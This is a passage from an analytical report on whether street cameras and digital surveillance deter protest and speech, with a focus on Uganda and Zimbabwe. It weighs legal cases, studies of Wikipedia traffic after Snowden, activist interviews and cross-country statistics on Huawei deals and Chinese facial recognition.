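where B is the benefit she sees in taking part, p is the chance she thinks police have of identifying her, and C is the cost of the reprisal if they do. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. If B is 10 and C is 200, she will march as long as she puts the chance of being identified below 10 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent. At 2 per cent the expected cost is only 4, so she goes. If new cameras lead her to raise her estimate to 10 per cent, the expected cost is 20 and she stays at home.

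In this model, a person responds to what she believes about surveillance, so a broken camera can deter her as well as a working one. In 2019 police officers in Maputo said that the city's cameras were not operating, but a passer-by could not tell by looking at a camera whether it worked. Police can also raise her estimate of the risk by announcing that they use facial recognition, as Ugandan police did in 2020. Campaigners who overstate what cameras can do may add to her fear.

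The severity of the reprisal matters just as much. If she risked only a small fine, and C was 20, she would march unless she put the chance of being identified at 50 per cent or more, so the cameras would make no difference to her. The same equipment should therefore deter more people where the police beat or abduct protesters than where they fine them. But if C was 2,000, a chance of just 0.5 per cent would keep her at home, and she would have stayed there even without the cameras. Cameras may therefore deter few additional people in the countries where protesters already fear the worst reprisals.

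Her decision also affects everyone else's. Suppose police have time to identify 100 people from the footage of a march. In a crowd of 5,000, each person has a 2 per cent chance of being among them. If 4,000 people stay away, the chance for each of the remaining 1,000 rises to 10 per cent, which gives some of them reason to leave too. A small initial fall in turnout can therefore grow. But a larger crowd lowers each person's risk only because police have limited time. If software could reliably identify everyone, marchers would be no safer among 5,000 people than among 1,000.

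Cameras should matter more to people who rely on anonymity than to prominent activists whom police already know. Among unknown marchers, the least committed drop out first. Someone for whom B is 30 would still go at any risk below 15 per cent, so surveillance could leave a protest with fewer but more committed marchers.

The model leaves out anger. News of surveillance or of a killing may make people care more about protesting, and if B rose from 10 to 25, the woman in the example would march even at a 10 per cent risk. Penney's objection also applies, since hardly anyone does such sums before going out. But the model's predictions depend only on the weaker assumption that people are less likely to do something the more dangerous it seems.

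### The problem of proof

Nobody can observe what a person would have done if the cameras had not been there. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) quotes Solove on the dilemma this creates for judges. If they accept people's own statements that surveillance deterred them, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but if they insist on independent evidence, often nobody can produce it. Schauer himself thought that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", as Penney (2016) notes in *Chilling Effects*.

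American judges have used this difficulty to turn claimants away. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After the 1967 Detroit riots, the US Army began collecting information about protests and political meetings. Most of it came from newspapers and other publications, but agents also attended public meetings and wrote down the speakers' names. The Army kept the reports in a computer data bank at Fort Holabird, Maryland. A group of civilians sued, arguing that the system discouraged them from exercising their right to free speech.

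The trial judge asked the plaintiffs' lawyer what exactly they were afraid of. He answered that in some future disorder the Army would arrive with a list of troublemakers and start rounding people up. He also said "we're not quite sure exactly what they have in mind", and that this uncertainty caused the chill. The judge dismissed the case without letting people who had monitored civilians testify, so the Supreme Court had little evidence of the system's effects.

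Five of the nine justices ruled against the civilians. They wrote that in the earlier cases the government had imposed something on the people who complained, such as an oath or a rule that they request certain political mail in writing from the post office, but the Army had required nothing of these civilians. To bring a case, the civilians needed to show an objective harm or the threat of a specific future one, and the mere existence of the system was neither. The lawyer's answer was weak as a legal argument, but it describes well how a watchlist might frighten people who don't know whether they are on it.

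The court took the same approach in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* in February 2013. Human rights groups, lawyers and journalists had challenged a law that allowed the government to intercept foreigners' communications, and some had spent money on travel to avoid discussing sensitive matters by phone or email. The majority called their fears "too speculative" and the costs of their precautions "self-inflicted". Because the interception was secret, the claimants could not show that the government had intercepted their own messages.

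Both rulings were about standing, the rule that a claimant must have suffered or be about to suffer an injury of her own, and neither found that surveillance leaves behaviour unchanged. Murray and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving chilling effects still makes courts more likely to favour surveillance. Security agencies can describe successful operations to a judge, but nobody can list the meetings that never took place. They also think the European Court of Human Rights has paid little attention to the effects of secret surveillance on society as a whole, even though it has warned that such surveillance could destroy democracy.

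### Web traffic after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor, showing that the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet on a vast scale. The surveillance was already under way, but most people had not known about it, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after the news broke.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. They asked people to rate which terms might get someone into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, American searches for the terms rated as risky fell by about 5 per cent, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. In the other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder".

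StatsChat (2014), a New Zealand statistics blog, called the American drop small but definite, and noted that searches in general kept increasing. It also pointed out that other categories of search had fallen in a similar way. If people were also searching less for terms that would not interest the government, fear of the government may not be the whole explanation.

In a more detailed study from 2016, Penney examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose them from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles received about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.8 million before the disclosures to 2.2 million afterwards. Penney then estimated the immediate change in June 2013, allowing for existing trends, and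 compared it with changes in views of less sensitive articles.

| Wikipedia articles | Estimated change in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, leaving out the one on Hamas | −24% |
| The 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | −26% |
| Domestic security, such as government agencies | −19%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | −2%, not statistically significant |
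| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

Keller reported in *The Chilling Effect Is Real* that traffic to the terrorism articles had fallen by almost 30 per cent. But English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its views that month, and Penney calculates that this leaves a fall of about 10 per cent that fear of surveillance could explain. The comparison with the domestic security articles is less stable, because their views fell by 19 per cent in one version of the analysis but by only 7 per cent after a statistical correction.

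The evidence that the effect lasted depends on leaving out one page, on Hamas, whose views rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that page included, the immediate fall is over 30 per cent, but the later trend does not change significantly. Without it, a monthly increase of about 41,000 views turns into a monthly decrease of about 26,000. Penney had a good reason to leave the page out, but a result that depends on that choice needs to be confirmed with other data.

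Some of the fall may have happened because interest in terrorism faded by the summer, after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 gave people a reason to read about it that spring. Articles about bridges and government agencies would not reveal this. Some readers may also have switched to other search engines, so fewer searches on Google do not necessarily mean that people stopped looking for the information. Penney's 2022 article cites research showing that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that collects less data about its users, rose after the disclosures.

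### Experiments and surveys

Experiments avoid these problems by reminding a randomly chosen half of the participants that the government monitors the internet, then comparing their behaviour with that of the others. In experiments by Elizabeth Stoycheff and her colleagues, which Stevens and colleagues summarise, people who received the reminder were less likely to engage in politics online and less willing to express opinions they thought most people did not share.

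Some of what these experiments measure is not a chilling effect. Stoycheff and her colleagues also found that surveillance reduced people's intention to break the law, which is the benign deterrence that Schauer excluded. Stevens and colleagues question how well the results apply outside an experiment. Participants who have just read about surveillance have it in mind when they answer, but commuters who pass the same camera every day may stop noticing it.

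The published experiments show effects in the same direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because researchers who find no effect often don't publish. Exact repetitions by independent teams would be better evidence. In a 2020 review, Moritz Büchi and colleagues called research on chilling effects "scarce and scattered".

Surveys reach more people but rely on what those people say about themselves. In 2013, the association PEN America surveyed American writers, and 28 per cent said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked internet users how they would respond to four hypothetical situations, but people may not know how they would react to a real one.

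The same survey results can be used to argue for or against a chilling effect. Keller reports that in a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, 70.7 per cent believed the government was monitoring them, but 89.1 per cent had not changed what they did online. Penney cites the same survey as evidence of a chilling effect. Both descriptions can be right if about one person in ten changed their behaviour. If one in ten people stayed away from a large march, their absence would hardly be visible unless they were the organisers.

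### From reading online to marching

These studies support the general idea that people avoid some lawful activities when they think the state is watching, but they are a poor guide to how many people cameras keep off the streets in Kampala or Algiers. A little fear is enough to make someone skip a Wikipedia article, since they lose almost nothing by doing so. People who march against their government usually have much stronger reasons and may already have accepted the risk of tear gas or bullets, which would make the effect on protest smaller than the effect on reading. But protesters also have more to fear, which would make the effect larger. Penney found no news reports of anyone arrested for reading Wikipedia, whereas Kenyans who considered protesting in 2025 knew that others had disappeared.

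The type of surveillance differs too. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, by Marthews and Tucker, contrasts internet monitoring with a police car parked beside the road. A driver reacts to the car because it suggests that the police are interested in her in particular, which mass data collection does not. Street cameras fall between the two, because people can see them but they film everyone who passes.

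The Snowden disclosures also gave researchers a clear date on which beliefs about surveillance changed. The nearest equivalent in the 11 countries is probably November 2020, when Ugandan police announced that they were using facial recognition to find protesters. But security forces killed at least 54 people that same month, so if Ugandans protested less afterwards, researchers could not tell from the timing whether surveillance or violence had deterred them.

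An experiment could in principle separate the two fears. Researchers might tell a random half of a district's residents how the local cameras work and later ask everyone whether they had joined a protest. But if the information frightened people, the researchers would have discouraged them from exercising a right. Telling people that the cameras were broken would be worse if that turned out to be wrong.

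Research on activists addresses the question more directly than research on web traffic. Stevens and colleagues describe a study of more than 70 American organisations in which surveillance made it harder to find meeting places, money and new members. Murray and colleagues, who interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, expect similar effects in every country, though their strength will vary. But they consider it "untenable" to separate the effects of one surveillance technique from those of the others. An activist who worries about informers, phone surveillance and street cameras may be unable to say which of them kept her at home.

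## Interviews with activists, opposition members and journalists

In Uganda and Zimbabwe, Murray and colleagues interviewed 44 people who knew or strongly suspected that their government had watched them. Most described similar effects. They censored themselves, people avoided anyone who might be under surveillance, and activists no longer trusted each other enough to organise on a large scale.

The researchers held 32 interviews in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe with members of opposition parties, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists. All of them tried to hold their governments to account, and many were well known. The researchers worked from a set of topics but let people describe their experiences in their own way. They asked how participants had found out about the surveillance, what they did differently afterwards, and how they reacted when someone else became a target.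 They looked for common themes but did not count how many people mentioned each one. All participants are anonymous, even those who had already told their stories in public.

### Self-censorship, avoidance and distrust

Self-censorship was usually far from complete. One Ugandan still criticised the government on television but had toned it down because the stations' owners, who also feared surveillance, had asked for restraint. "Now I have to talk in parables," this participant said. Another Ugandan, who had been in prison, considered before posting anything online whether it was worth going back for. In Zimbabwe, an artist's group had turned away well-paying clients because the work might have brought the group into conflict with the authorities.

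About a third of one well-known Zimbabwean's tweets came from people in civil society, business and even government who were afraid to publish them themselves. Because the information still reached the public, a count of critical tweets might not have revealed a chilling effect, even though fewer people were speaking under their own names.

Ugandan participants in particular said that others avoided them. Some people were afraid to be seen with them, and potential partners believed that government agents were following them. One participant said that even embassies kept contact to a minimum because they thought it put them at risk. The participants could only infer these motives. An embassy might see less of an activist to stay on good terms with the government, and a former supporter might have lost interest. But one Ugandan did admit to staying away from "politically charged people" on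 social media to avoid being linked to their group.

The loss of trust had the most direct effect on protest. One Zimbabwean activist stopped organising big demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends, because a larger circle was more likely to include someone who would expose the organisers. Another insisted on a "chain of trust" before mobilising anyone. A Ugandan participant said it was impossible to organise by phone because people assumed the state had infiltrated the network. Such precautions protect a group from informers, but they also stop it from growing because strangers don't hear about its protests.

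The activist who gave up big demonstrations had an unusually good reason to be suspicious. According to Stevens and colleagues, she had been in a relationship with a state agent who used a false name and never let her see his identity documents. Before one demonstration he rang to ask whether she was going. She told him she was busy at home, went anyway and saw him there. Murray and colleagues quote her several times when discussing trust, so that part of their account depends a good deal on one person's extreme experience.

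### Informers and phones in Zimbabwe

Stevens and colleagues studied Zimbabwe in more detail, apparently using the same 12 interviews, since many of the quotations are identical. Eleven were with people the state had watched and one was with a state security officer, who explained how surveillance worked. If the interviews are the same, 43 of the 44 people in the larger study were targets of surveillance and the other worked for the state. The paper on Zimbabwe also draws on court documents and press reports.

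The officer and the activists described a surveillance system that relied heavily on people. Digital surveillance has spread in rich countries partly because it is cheaper than paying staff to follow suspects. In Zimbabwe, wages are so low that an informer often costs less than the technology. One participant whom state agents abducted said the agents had watched the house for about ten days beforehand. They had pretended to have punctures so that they could stop nearby, and had bribed the gardener.

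Informers also get around encryption, because every member of a WhatsApp group can read the messages and take a screenshot. One participant's uncle was arrested after he shared a mock prayer about the former president in a group he thought contained only friends. Another participant said informers had reported on conversations in beer halls and at church gatherings before people began to talk online.

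The authorities sometimes made sure people knew about the surveillance. When one activist went to a police station to give notice of a meeting, officers asked her about her social media posts instead. Interrogators showed people material the state had collected on them. In 2007 the state secretly filmed Pius Ncube, the Catholic archbishop of Bulawayo and a prominent critic of President Robert Mugabe, in bed with a woman. Television news broadcast the pictures, and Ncube resigned and stopped commenting publicly on politics. The then state security minister later warned others not to denigrate the president, adding that "we will visit your bedrooms".

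Stevens and colleagues argue that such deliberate intimidation is "undeniable evidence" that chilling effects exist. It is evidence that officials believe in these effects, but officials can be wrong about whether intimidation works. Ncube's silence is better evidence of a chilling effect, although the scandal might have ended his career as archbishop even if he had not been afraid.

The Zimbabwean paper mainly argues that researchers should ask how far surveillance has changed what people do, instead of whether it has silenced them. One participant wrote posts and deleted them several times, and also censored what her organisation published. Others changed their phone numbers often or left social gatherings without saying goodbye. One said most activists were in hiding. A yes-or-no survey question would put an activist who now chooses her words more carefully in the same category as one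 who has gone into hiding.

### Women, relatives and colleagues

Surveillance also harmed people around the targets. One Zimbabwean said that three or four colleagues had been offered money for information in the past year. This participant now locked the office before going to the toilet and would not leave coffee in the kitchen for fear of poison. Another participant had withdrawn from relatives whose political loyalties seemed unclear, and said the strain had affected their relationship with their partner. An organisation whose leader had been abducted lost business clients, and several women's rights groups distanced themselves from it. It also reportedly received fewer comments online.

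The woman whose partner was an agent said that experiences like hers had scared away women who were just becoming activists. Informers can enter men's private lives in the same way, but women face additional threats. *Spyware and Digital Surveillance Targeting Women in Uganda* (2026), a report by the Women of Uganda Network (WOUGNET), describes sexualised harassment, attacks on women's reputations and threats against their relatives. CADE's *WOUGNET report finds surveillance is restricting women’s public participation in Uganda* gives the figures from its survey of 16 journalists, lawyers, activists and other women in public roles.

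| What the women said | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Surveillance affected their willingness to speak publicly | 16 |
| It affected organising or mobilising | 14 |
| Women in public roles are targeted differently from men | 14 |
| Someone had monitored or interfered with their communications | 13 |
| They had experienced online harassment or impersonation | 8 |

The network chose the women deliberately and states that they do not represent Ugandan women in general. The original percentages, such as 81.3 per cent for 13 women, are too precise for a group of 16. But the women's agreement on speaking out is striking, because three of them did not believe anyone had interfered with their own communications. They may have been reacting to what had happened to others.

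Most of these interviews were with professionals and prominent activists. The year before, the network had held focus groups with 25 less prominent women, including sex workers and women with disabilities. WOUGNET's *Safeguarding Digital Rights* (2025) reports that these women also described fear, distrust and self-censorship, and linked them to phishing, digital coercion and police demands for private data. A sex worker who needs to keep her work secret may fear the police for reasons that have little to do with politics.

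### Journalists and their sources

In the largest of these studies, *Biometric Digital Identity Programs and Independent Journalism in Uganda*, Kakaire, Ssenabulya and Kimumwe (2023) questioned 80 media workers, who were not selected for having been watched. They did the study for the African Centre for Media Excellence, which trains Ugandan journalists and campaigns for press freedom. At least half of the respondents said they censored themselves for fear of reprisals linked to state surveillance. About a third had difficulty reaching sources, especially whistleblowers.

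The study was mainly about Uganda's national identity cards and compulsory SIM registration. Journalists' main fear was that officials could use their personal data to identify them and intercept their communications. Some stopped using their real names, and others dropped stories that criticised the government or the security agencies.

The sample covered ten regions and included reporters, editors, managers and presenters, nearly half of them in radio. It was still not a random sample of Ugandan journalists. The researchers questioned seven people in each of nine regions, however many journalists worked there, and 17 in the central region, which includes Kampala. Even a random sample of 80 would leave considerable uncertainty. If exactly half of such a sample censored themselves, the 95 per cent margin of error would be:

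1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points

The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 61 per cent. This range does not account for errors from how the researchers chose people or worded questions. Kakaire and colleagues also note that advertising contracts give outsiders influence over media companies. A journalist might therefore drop a story to protect her employer's income, and an interviewer who asks only about surveillance could easily miss that.

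The law that journalists in Zimbabwe fear most is the Interception of Communications Act of 2007, which lets a minister authorise interception without a judge and requires phone and internet companies to make their systems suitable for it. Stevens and colleagues cite research in which reporters said that the act had created fear, increased self-censorship and limited their access to sources. The researchers interviewed only about ten journalists, nearly all from private newspapers, because few people were willing to discuss the subject.

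Those journalists were more willing to cover some scandals than others. One said that reporters had hesitated to cover looting at the state oil company in about 2010 because senior military and intelligence officials were involved. Another felt comfortable reporting the theft of constituency funds in 2013, when the suspects were members of parliament. The same surveillance law applied in both cases. The journalists seem to have most feared what powerful people might do to them, and surveillance made it more likely that those people would find out about an investigation in time to stop it.

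Some journalists keep working despite their fear. In May 2025, Apple warned Canary Mugume, an investigative reporter for Uganda's NBS Television, that someone was targeting his iPhone with spyware. Two months later, men attacked him in his car, beat him and took only his phone. In KRC FM's *Targeted, tracked, and silenced*, he says he has often thought of leaving journalism but stays because people rely on his information to make decisions. He worried more about his family than himself. He does not say whether fear has led him to avoid any stories.

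### The 2025 study by Unwanted Witness

In June 2025, the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness launched a report in Harare on surveillance, spyware and civil society (Unwanted Witness, 2025). It includes case studies of Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe, which are also in the IDS study, and of Ethiopia, South Africa and Malawi. The group concluded that surveillance was encouraging self-censorship and eroding public trust.

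The researchers spent a year on desk research, legal analysis and interviews with "stakeholders", according to Monitor's *Ugandans under State surveillance ahead of 2026 elections* (2025). Neither that article nor the launch statement includes the number of interviewees or how the researchers chose them. The report is a useful catalogue of cases and laws, but Murray and colleagues provide much better evidence of how people responded, because they explain whom they interviewed and quote them at length.

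The report's Ugandan cases include pressure that did not depend on technology. Security agencies demanded lists of donors and of people who had attended training sessions, which could identify them without facial recognition. Some organisations moved their activities online but encountered phishing and malware. Others avoided publicity and worked almost in secret to protect their staff and the people they helped.

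The report also alleges, according to Monitor, that cameras cover all the roads leading to Bobi Wine's home, as well as routes to his party's offices and One Love Beach, his entertainment venue. It adds that the authorities used cameras to follow him during the 2021 election, when they were also tapping his phone. If the claim about his home is accurate, those cameras are stronger evidence of political targeting than the ones on Maputo's main avenues, because traffic would not explain a camera on every road to one politician's house.

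However, some of this information probably comes from Wine or his party, since the report also gives his view that the surveillance is a sign of the government's weakness. Photographs and a map of the cameras could confirm the claim, but they would need to include similar roads nearby, in case the police had installed cameras on those too.

### Who took part and who did not

None of these studies can show what share of Ugandans or Zimbabweans have been deterred by surveillance. Murray and colleagues chose people who had been watched or strongly suspected it, which can make an effect look much more common than it is. Suppose a city has 1,000 activists, 100 of whom believe that the state is watching them. If 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900 censor themselves, interviews with the first group would give a rate of 80 per cent, while the rate for all 1,000 would be 17 per cent.

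An anxious person may be more likely both to suspect that someone is following her and to stop posting about politics, so her anxiety could explain some of the change that she attributes to surveillance. Murray and colleagues interviewed targets of surveillance because they wanted accounts of actual harm, which these people were best placed to give. That is a sensible way to find out what surveillance can do to someone, and they did not present their results as a survey.

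The people most affected by surveillance may be missing from these interviews. People who left politics years ago are hard to find and may not want to talk, and people who were too frightened to become activists are not on any organisation's membership list. Stevens and colleagues found their participants through trusted local networks, and several people they approached declined or did not reply. They write that research on chilling effects is itself "to an extent, chilled". Bulawayo24 quotes a similar warning from Intelwatch, a South African group that monitors intelligence agencies, about Zimbabweans "too fearful or traumatised to share their experiences".

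In her foreword to Roberts and Mare's book, Jane Duncan, who studies surveillance at the University of Glasgow, writes that the harm from surveillance technology is less visible than the harm from conventional weapons. Researchers can connect an arms sale to deaths and injuries. When surveillance leads an activist to resign quietly, there is even less evidence of harm than when the police arrest one.

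Interviewing only targets exaggerates how widely surveillance affects people, but leaving out those who gave up understates how often it has its worst effects. Researchers could reduce both problems by taking an association's membership list from before an election and trying to contact everyone on it, including those who had since left. They would have to protect the list carefully, because the security services could also use it.

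### What agreement between the studies adds

Wairagala Wakabi co-wrote the interview study and co-edited the 2026 IDS report, so the study does not provide fully independent support for the report's claim about a chilling effect. Paul Kimumwe, who also co-wrote the interview study, worked for Wakabi at CIPESA and co-wrote the study of 80 Ugandan media workers. CIPESA had already described surveillance as "a weakening force to civil society" in 2021, two years before the interview study appeared. NewsDay's *‘Massive deception over Zimbabwean journalism’* reports that Intelwatch cited the Unwanted Witness study in its own later report. There is therefore less independent evidence than the number of reports reaching the same conclusion suggests.

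This doesn't mean that Wakabi or Kimumwe distorted what people told them. Five other researchers co-wrote the interview study, British public research funds paid for it, and it includes enough quotations for readers to judge the themes. The paper on Zimbabwe, which neither man co-wrote, reaches similar conclusions. But its authors also co-wrote the larger study, and it apparently uses the same interviews, so it offers a fuller analysis of the same evidence.

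Murray and colleagues also reply to Solove's objection that anyone can claim to have been deterred. They argue that a pattern across many interviews is more convincing than one person's assertion. This argument is good but limited. Anonymous participants had no court case to win, and some described harms, such as losing paying clients, that they had little reason to invent. However, activists have a political interest in exposing surveillance, and people who move in the same circles may learn to describe it in similar terms.

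The researchers called the similarity between Uganda and Zimbabwe "striking", given the countries' different politics and cultures. The similarity makes it less likely that the effects come from something peculiar to one country, such as Zimbabwe's economic crisis. But the researchers chose similar people in both countries and asked them similar questions, and both governments have imprisoned and tortured opponents. Similar findings from two repressive states are weak evidence of what would happen in Mauritius or Senegal.

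Murray and colleagues cite research on British protests against fracking to show that the pattern extends further. Landowners there stopped letting protesters camp on their land after hearing from the police. These landowners risked far less than a Ugandan activist does, but they also kept their distance. The British case supports Murray and colleagues' view that avoidance can occur where repression is mild, but it doesn't show how common this is.

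### Cameras among other fears

The Ugandans and Zimbabweans quoted in the two interview papers talk about informers, phones, social media and the danger of arrest or abduction, as did the young Kenyans whom Amnesty International interviewed. None of the quoted Ugandans or Zimbabweans mentions street cameras or facial recognition. The only person Murray and colleagues quote on police filming comes from the British research. That interviewee said officers with body cameras filmed young people who supported the protest camp, and that some local people were too scared to get involved.

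The interviewers asked about surveillance in general, so cameras may have affected the participants even though they did not mention them. Some may have had cameras in mind when they spoke of always looking over their shoulders. Others may have been so well known to the authorities that another camera made no difference.

The researchers do not regard this as a flaw, because they think studying one technique alone would take it out of context. Their approach makes sense for judging the combined harm of surveillance. But a government deciding whether to buy 1,000 more cameras, or a judge deciding whether to order them switched off, needs to know what difference the cameras make. Removing every camera in Harare would probably change little for the activist who trusted no one after her relationship with an agent.

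Cameras could still make the effects of informers worse. Activists who demonstrate only with a few trusted friends are less likely to be betrayed, but they lose the protection of a crowd and might be more vulnerable to facial recognition. This risk is plausible, but none of the participants describes it.

In the introduction to its 2026 interview with Wakabi, CIVICUS said that smart-city systems have a chilling effect on assembly and expression. No published interview study appears to have asked people in the 11 countries specifically how cameras or facial recognition changed their behaviour. The closest work from 2026, the Women of Uganda Network's survey, was about spyware and other digital surveillance.

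Researchers could estimate how much cameras matter apart from other dangers by asking many people which of two imaginary marches they would rather join. The descriptions would vary at random in whether they mentioned facial recognition cameras, phone tracking, a suspected informer or recent arrests. People do not always act as they say they would, but nobody would have to attend a real march or be misled about a real camera. If researchers included people who had never protested, they could also learn whether cameras matter most to those who still expect to remain anonymous.

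## Cross-country statistics on technology, repression and protest

Interviews show how surveillance affected particular people, but not whether governments usually become more repressive once they have the technology. Researchers can look for such a pattern by comparing many countries over many years. The main study of this kind found that online repression increased in autocracies after deals with Huawei, but found no clear change in democracies. Its evidence about street cameras is much weaker, and it did not measure fear.

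### Repression after Huawei's deals

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a 2025 paper by the political scientists Carter and Carter, examines 153 Huawei projects recorded by AidData, worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. It measures repression with V-Dem's annual expert ratings of each country. Four of these ratings concern the internet: how often the government blocks political content, how often it shuts the internet down, how thoroughly it monitors social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for a political post.

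Carter and Carter used generalized synthetic control, which estimates how each recipient's rating would have changed without the deal. Comparing each country before and after its deal would be misleading, because the internet was spreading everywhere and giving every government more to censor. Comparing recipients directly with other countries would also be a problem, because recipients tended to be more populous, poorer and closer to China.

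The researchers first identify trends shared by the ratings of countries that had no Huawei deals. They then measure how closely a recipient's rating followed those trends in the years before its deal (Carter and Carter required at least five such years). Finally, they project the recipient's rating forward as if it had kept following the trends in the same way. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and the actual rating.

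Suppose the rating for social media monitoring rises by 0.2 in countries without a deal, and a recipient's rating used to move 1.5 times as much as theirs. Without a deal, it should rise by 0.3. If it rises by 0.7, the estimated effect is 0.4. The full model is:

Y = βT + δX + λf + ε

Y is a country's rating in a given year, and T changes from 0 to 1 when the country gets its deal. X stands for conditions such as income, protests and coup attempts, f for the shared trends, and λ for how strongly the country follows them. β is the effect of the deal, and ε is chance variation.

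Carter and Carter did this separately for autocracies and democracies. The table shows their results for deals of at least $1 million, alongside those of their earlier study of Africa alone (Carter and Carter 2022), which has the same main title. Positive numbers mean more repression, and asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Rating | Autocracies worldwide | Democracies worldwide | African autocracies |
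|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | +0.40* | +0.08 | +0.31* |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43* | −0.13 | +0.20 |
| Social media monitoring | +0.40* | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Arrests for online content | +0.21* | −0.18 | +0.14* |

V-Dem's ratings have no natural unit, so Carter and Carter compare the effects with the average gap between autocracies and democracies. For filtering, the averages are 0.94 and −1.28, a gap of 2.22. An effect of 0.40 is 18 per cent of that gap. They put the effects on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 per cent of the gap, and the effect on arrests at about 10 per cent. Ten years after a deal, the effect on shutdowns had grown to about 35 per cent. These changes are substantial, though most of the gap existed before Huawei arrived.

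There may have been an effect in democracies even though the estimates show no clear one. The monitoring estimates for autocracies and democracies differ by 0.19, but the standard error of that difference, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 0.21, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For shutdowns, the difference is 0.56 and the standard error is 0.17, which is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence that the type of government matters is therefore good for shutdowns but poor for monitoring, the rating closest to surveillance.

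Among democracies, Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024) reports larger effects where courts, the press and civil society were weak. For shutdowns, the estimated effect is 0.91 − 1.05 × R, where R is V-Dem's score for the rule of law, from 0 to 1. The effect would be about 0.4 in a democracy scoring 0.5 and almost zero in one scoring 0.9. If this is right, a country such as Zambia or Senegal can't rely on elections alone to prevent abuse.

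### How the African results compare

The 2022 study covered 84 projects in 32 African countries, worth nearly $400 million. Autocracies received 81 per cent of the money, and Cameroon and Chad each received more than all of Africa's democracies combined. In the worldwide data, by contrast, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get a deal once Carter and Carter controlled for population, income and Chinese aid.

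All four African estimates point in the same direction as the worldwide ones, but they are smaller, and only two are statistically significant. For deals of at least $10 million, all four are larger and significant. But only seven African autocracies had deals that big, and only nine had deals of $1 million or more, so one or two unusual countries could change the result. Using another method, the same study found that African democracies shut down the internet *more* often after a deal, but that finding is based on five countries at most.

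Carter and Carter also looked for an increase in large-scale repression, such as security forces using excessive force against crowds, and found essentially none in Africa. They had expected this, because a government that can pick out individual opponents has less need for large-scale repression.

The two studies use the same records of Huawei's deals and the same expert ratings, so the African results do not independently confirm the worldwide ones.

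### What the data leave out

About 90 per cent of the money in the worldwide study went to projects that AidData classes as "communications". This category includes surveillance equipment as well as telephone and internet networks. Carter and Carter could not separate them, so the data do not show how much was spent on cameras.

Network equipment is a more obvious cause of the reported effects than street cameras, which cannot block websites or shut down the internet. Huawei's networks generally include devices that inspect internet traffic and can block parts of it. Researchers have found such devices in 72 countries and evidence of their use for censorship in at least 18.

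Many of the systems in the IDS study are also missing from AidData's records, which cover Huawei but not ZTE and so exclude the main projects in Nigeria, Mozambique and Zambia. Even Huawei's camera systems are poorly covered. Only three of the 11 IDS countries (Algeria, Rwanda and Uganda) are among the 15 leading African recipients listed in the 2022 study. Kenya is not on that list, although Huawei had been supplying the cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa since 2014. Uganda ranks last, and its recorded equipment included 20 cameras at 10 places in Kampala. The data end in 2017, before Uganda's main Huawei system and the launch of the Mauritian one.

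Huawei's contracts are often secret, as Carter and Carter acknowledge. They argue that this makes their estimates too low, because some countries with undisclosed deals are counted in the comparison group. That is right if deals are missing more or less at random. But if deals are easier to discover in countries where growing repression has attracted journalists, the estimates could be too high.

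The ratings depend on expert opinion. An expert who has read about Huawei in Uganda might assume that monitoring increased there and rate the country accordingly. To check for this, Carter and Carter tested whether Chinese aid, weapons and official loans had similar effects, and wrote that they found no evidence of any. But five of their 24 estimates are significant, when chance alone would produce about one. These five include higher ratings for monitoring and arrests in autocracies that received large Chinese loans.

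The monitoring result is the least robust of the four. When Carter and Carter used a different method, the estimated effect on monitoring in autocracies fell from 0.40 to 0.04, while the effects on filtering, shutdowns and arrests shrank but remained significant. Ratings from Freedom House, an American democracy group, also worsened in autocracies after Huawei deals, which makes it somewhat less likely that the results come from mistakes by V-Dem's experts.

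None of these ratings measures a chilling effect. V-Dem's rating for arrests, for example, measures how likely someone is to be arrested if she posts something against the government, not whether she decides to post.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring how facial recognition affects protest. It combines data on police contracts for facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, a level of local government, with 9,267 episodes of unrest reported between 2014 and 2020. These episodes include protests, public demands, and threats such as calls for a boycott.

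Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. The places with the most software would therefore also have a history of unrest, and a simple comparison could make the software appear to have caused it. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using data on rain, thunder and visibility, which affect whether people gather on a particular day and which police cannot control. They tested whether weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where police had already bought more facial recognition.

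Where the stock of police contracts was one standard deviation larger (a fairly big difference between prefectures), the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller, at 0.69 rather than 0.92. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect was less than half as large. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as schools and hospitals. The last result makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because well-run local governments had both more technology and less unrest.

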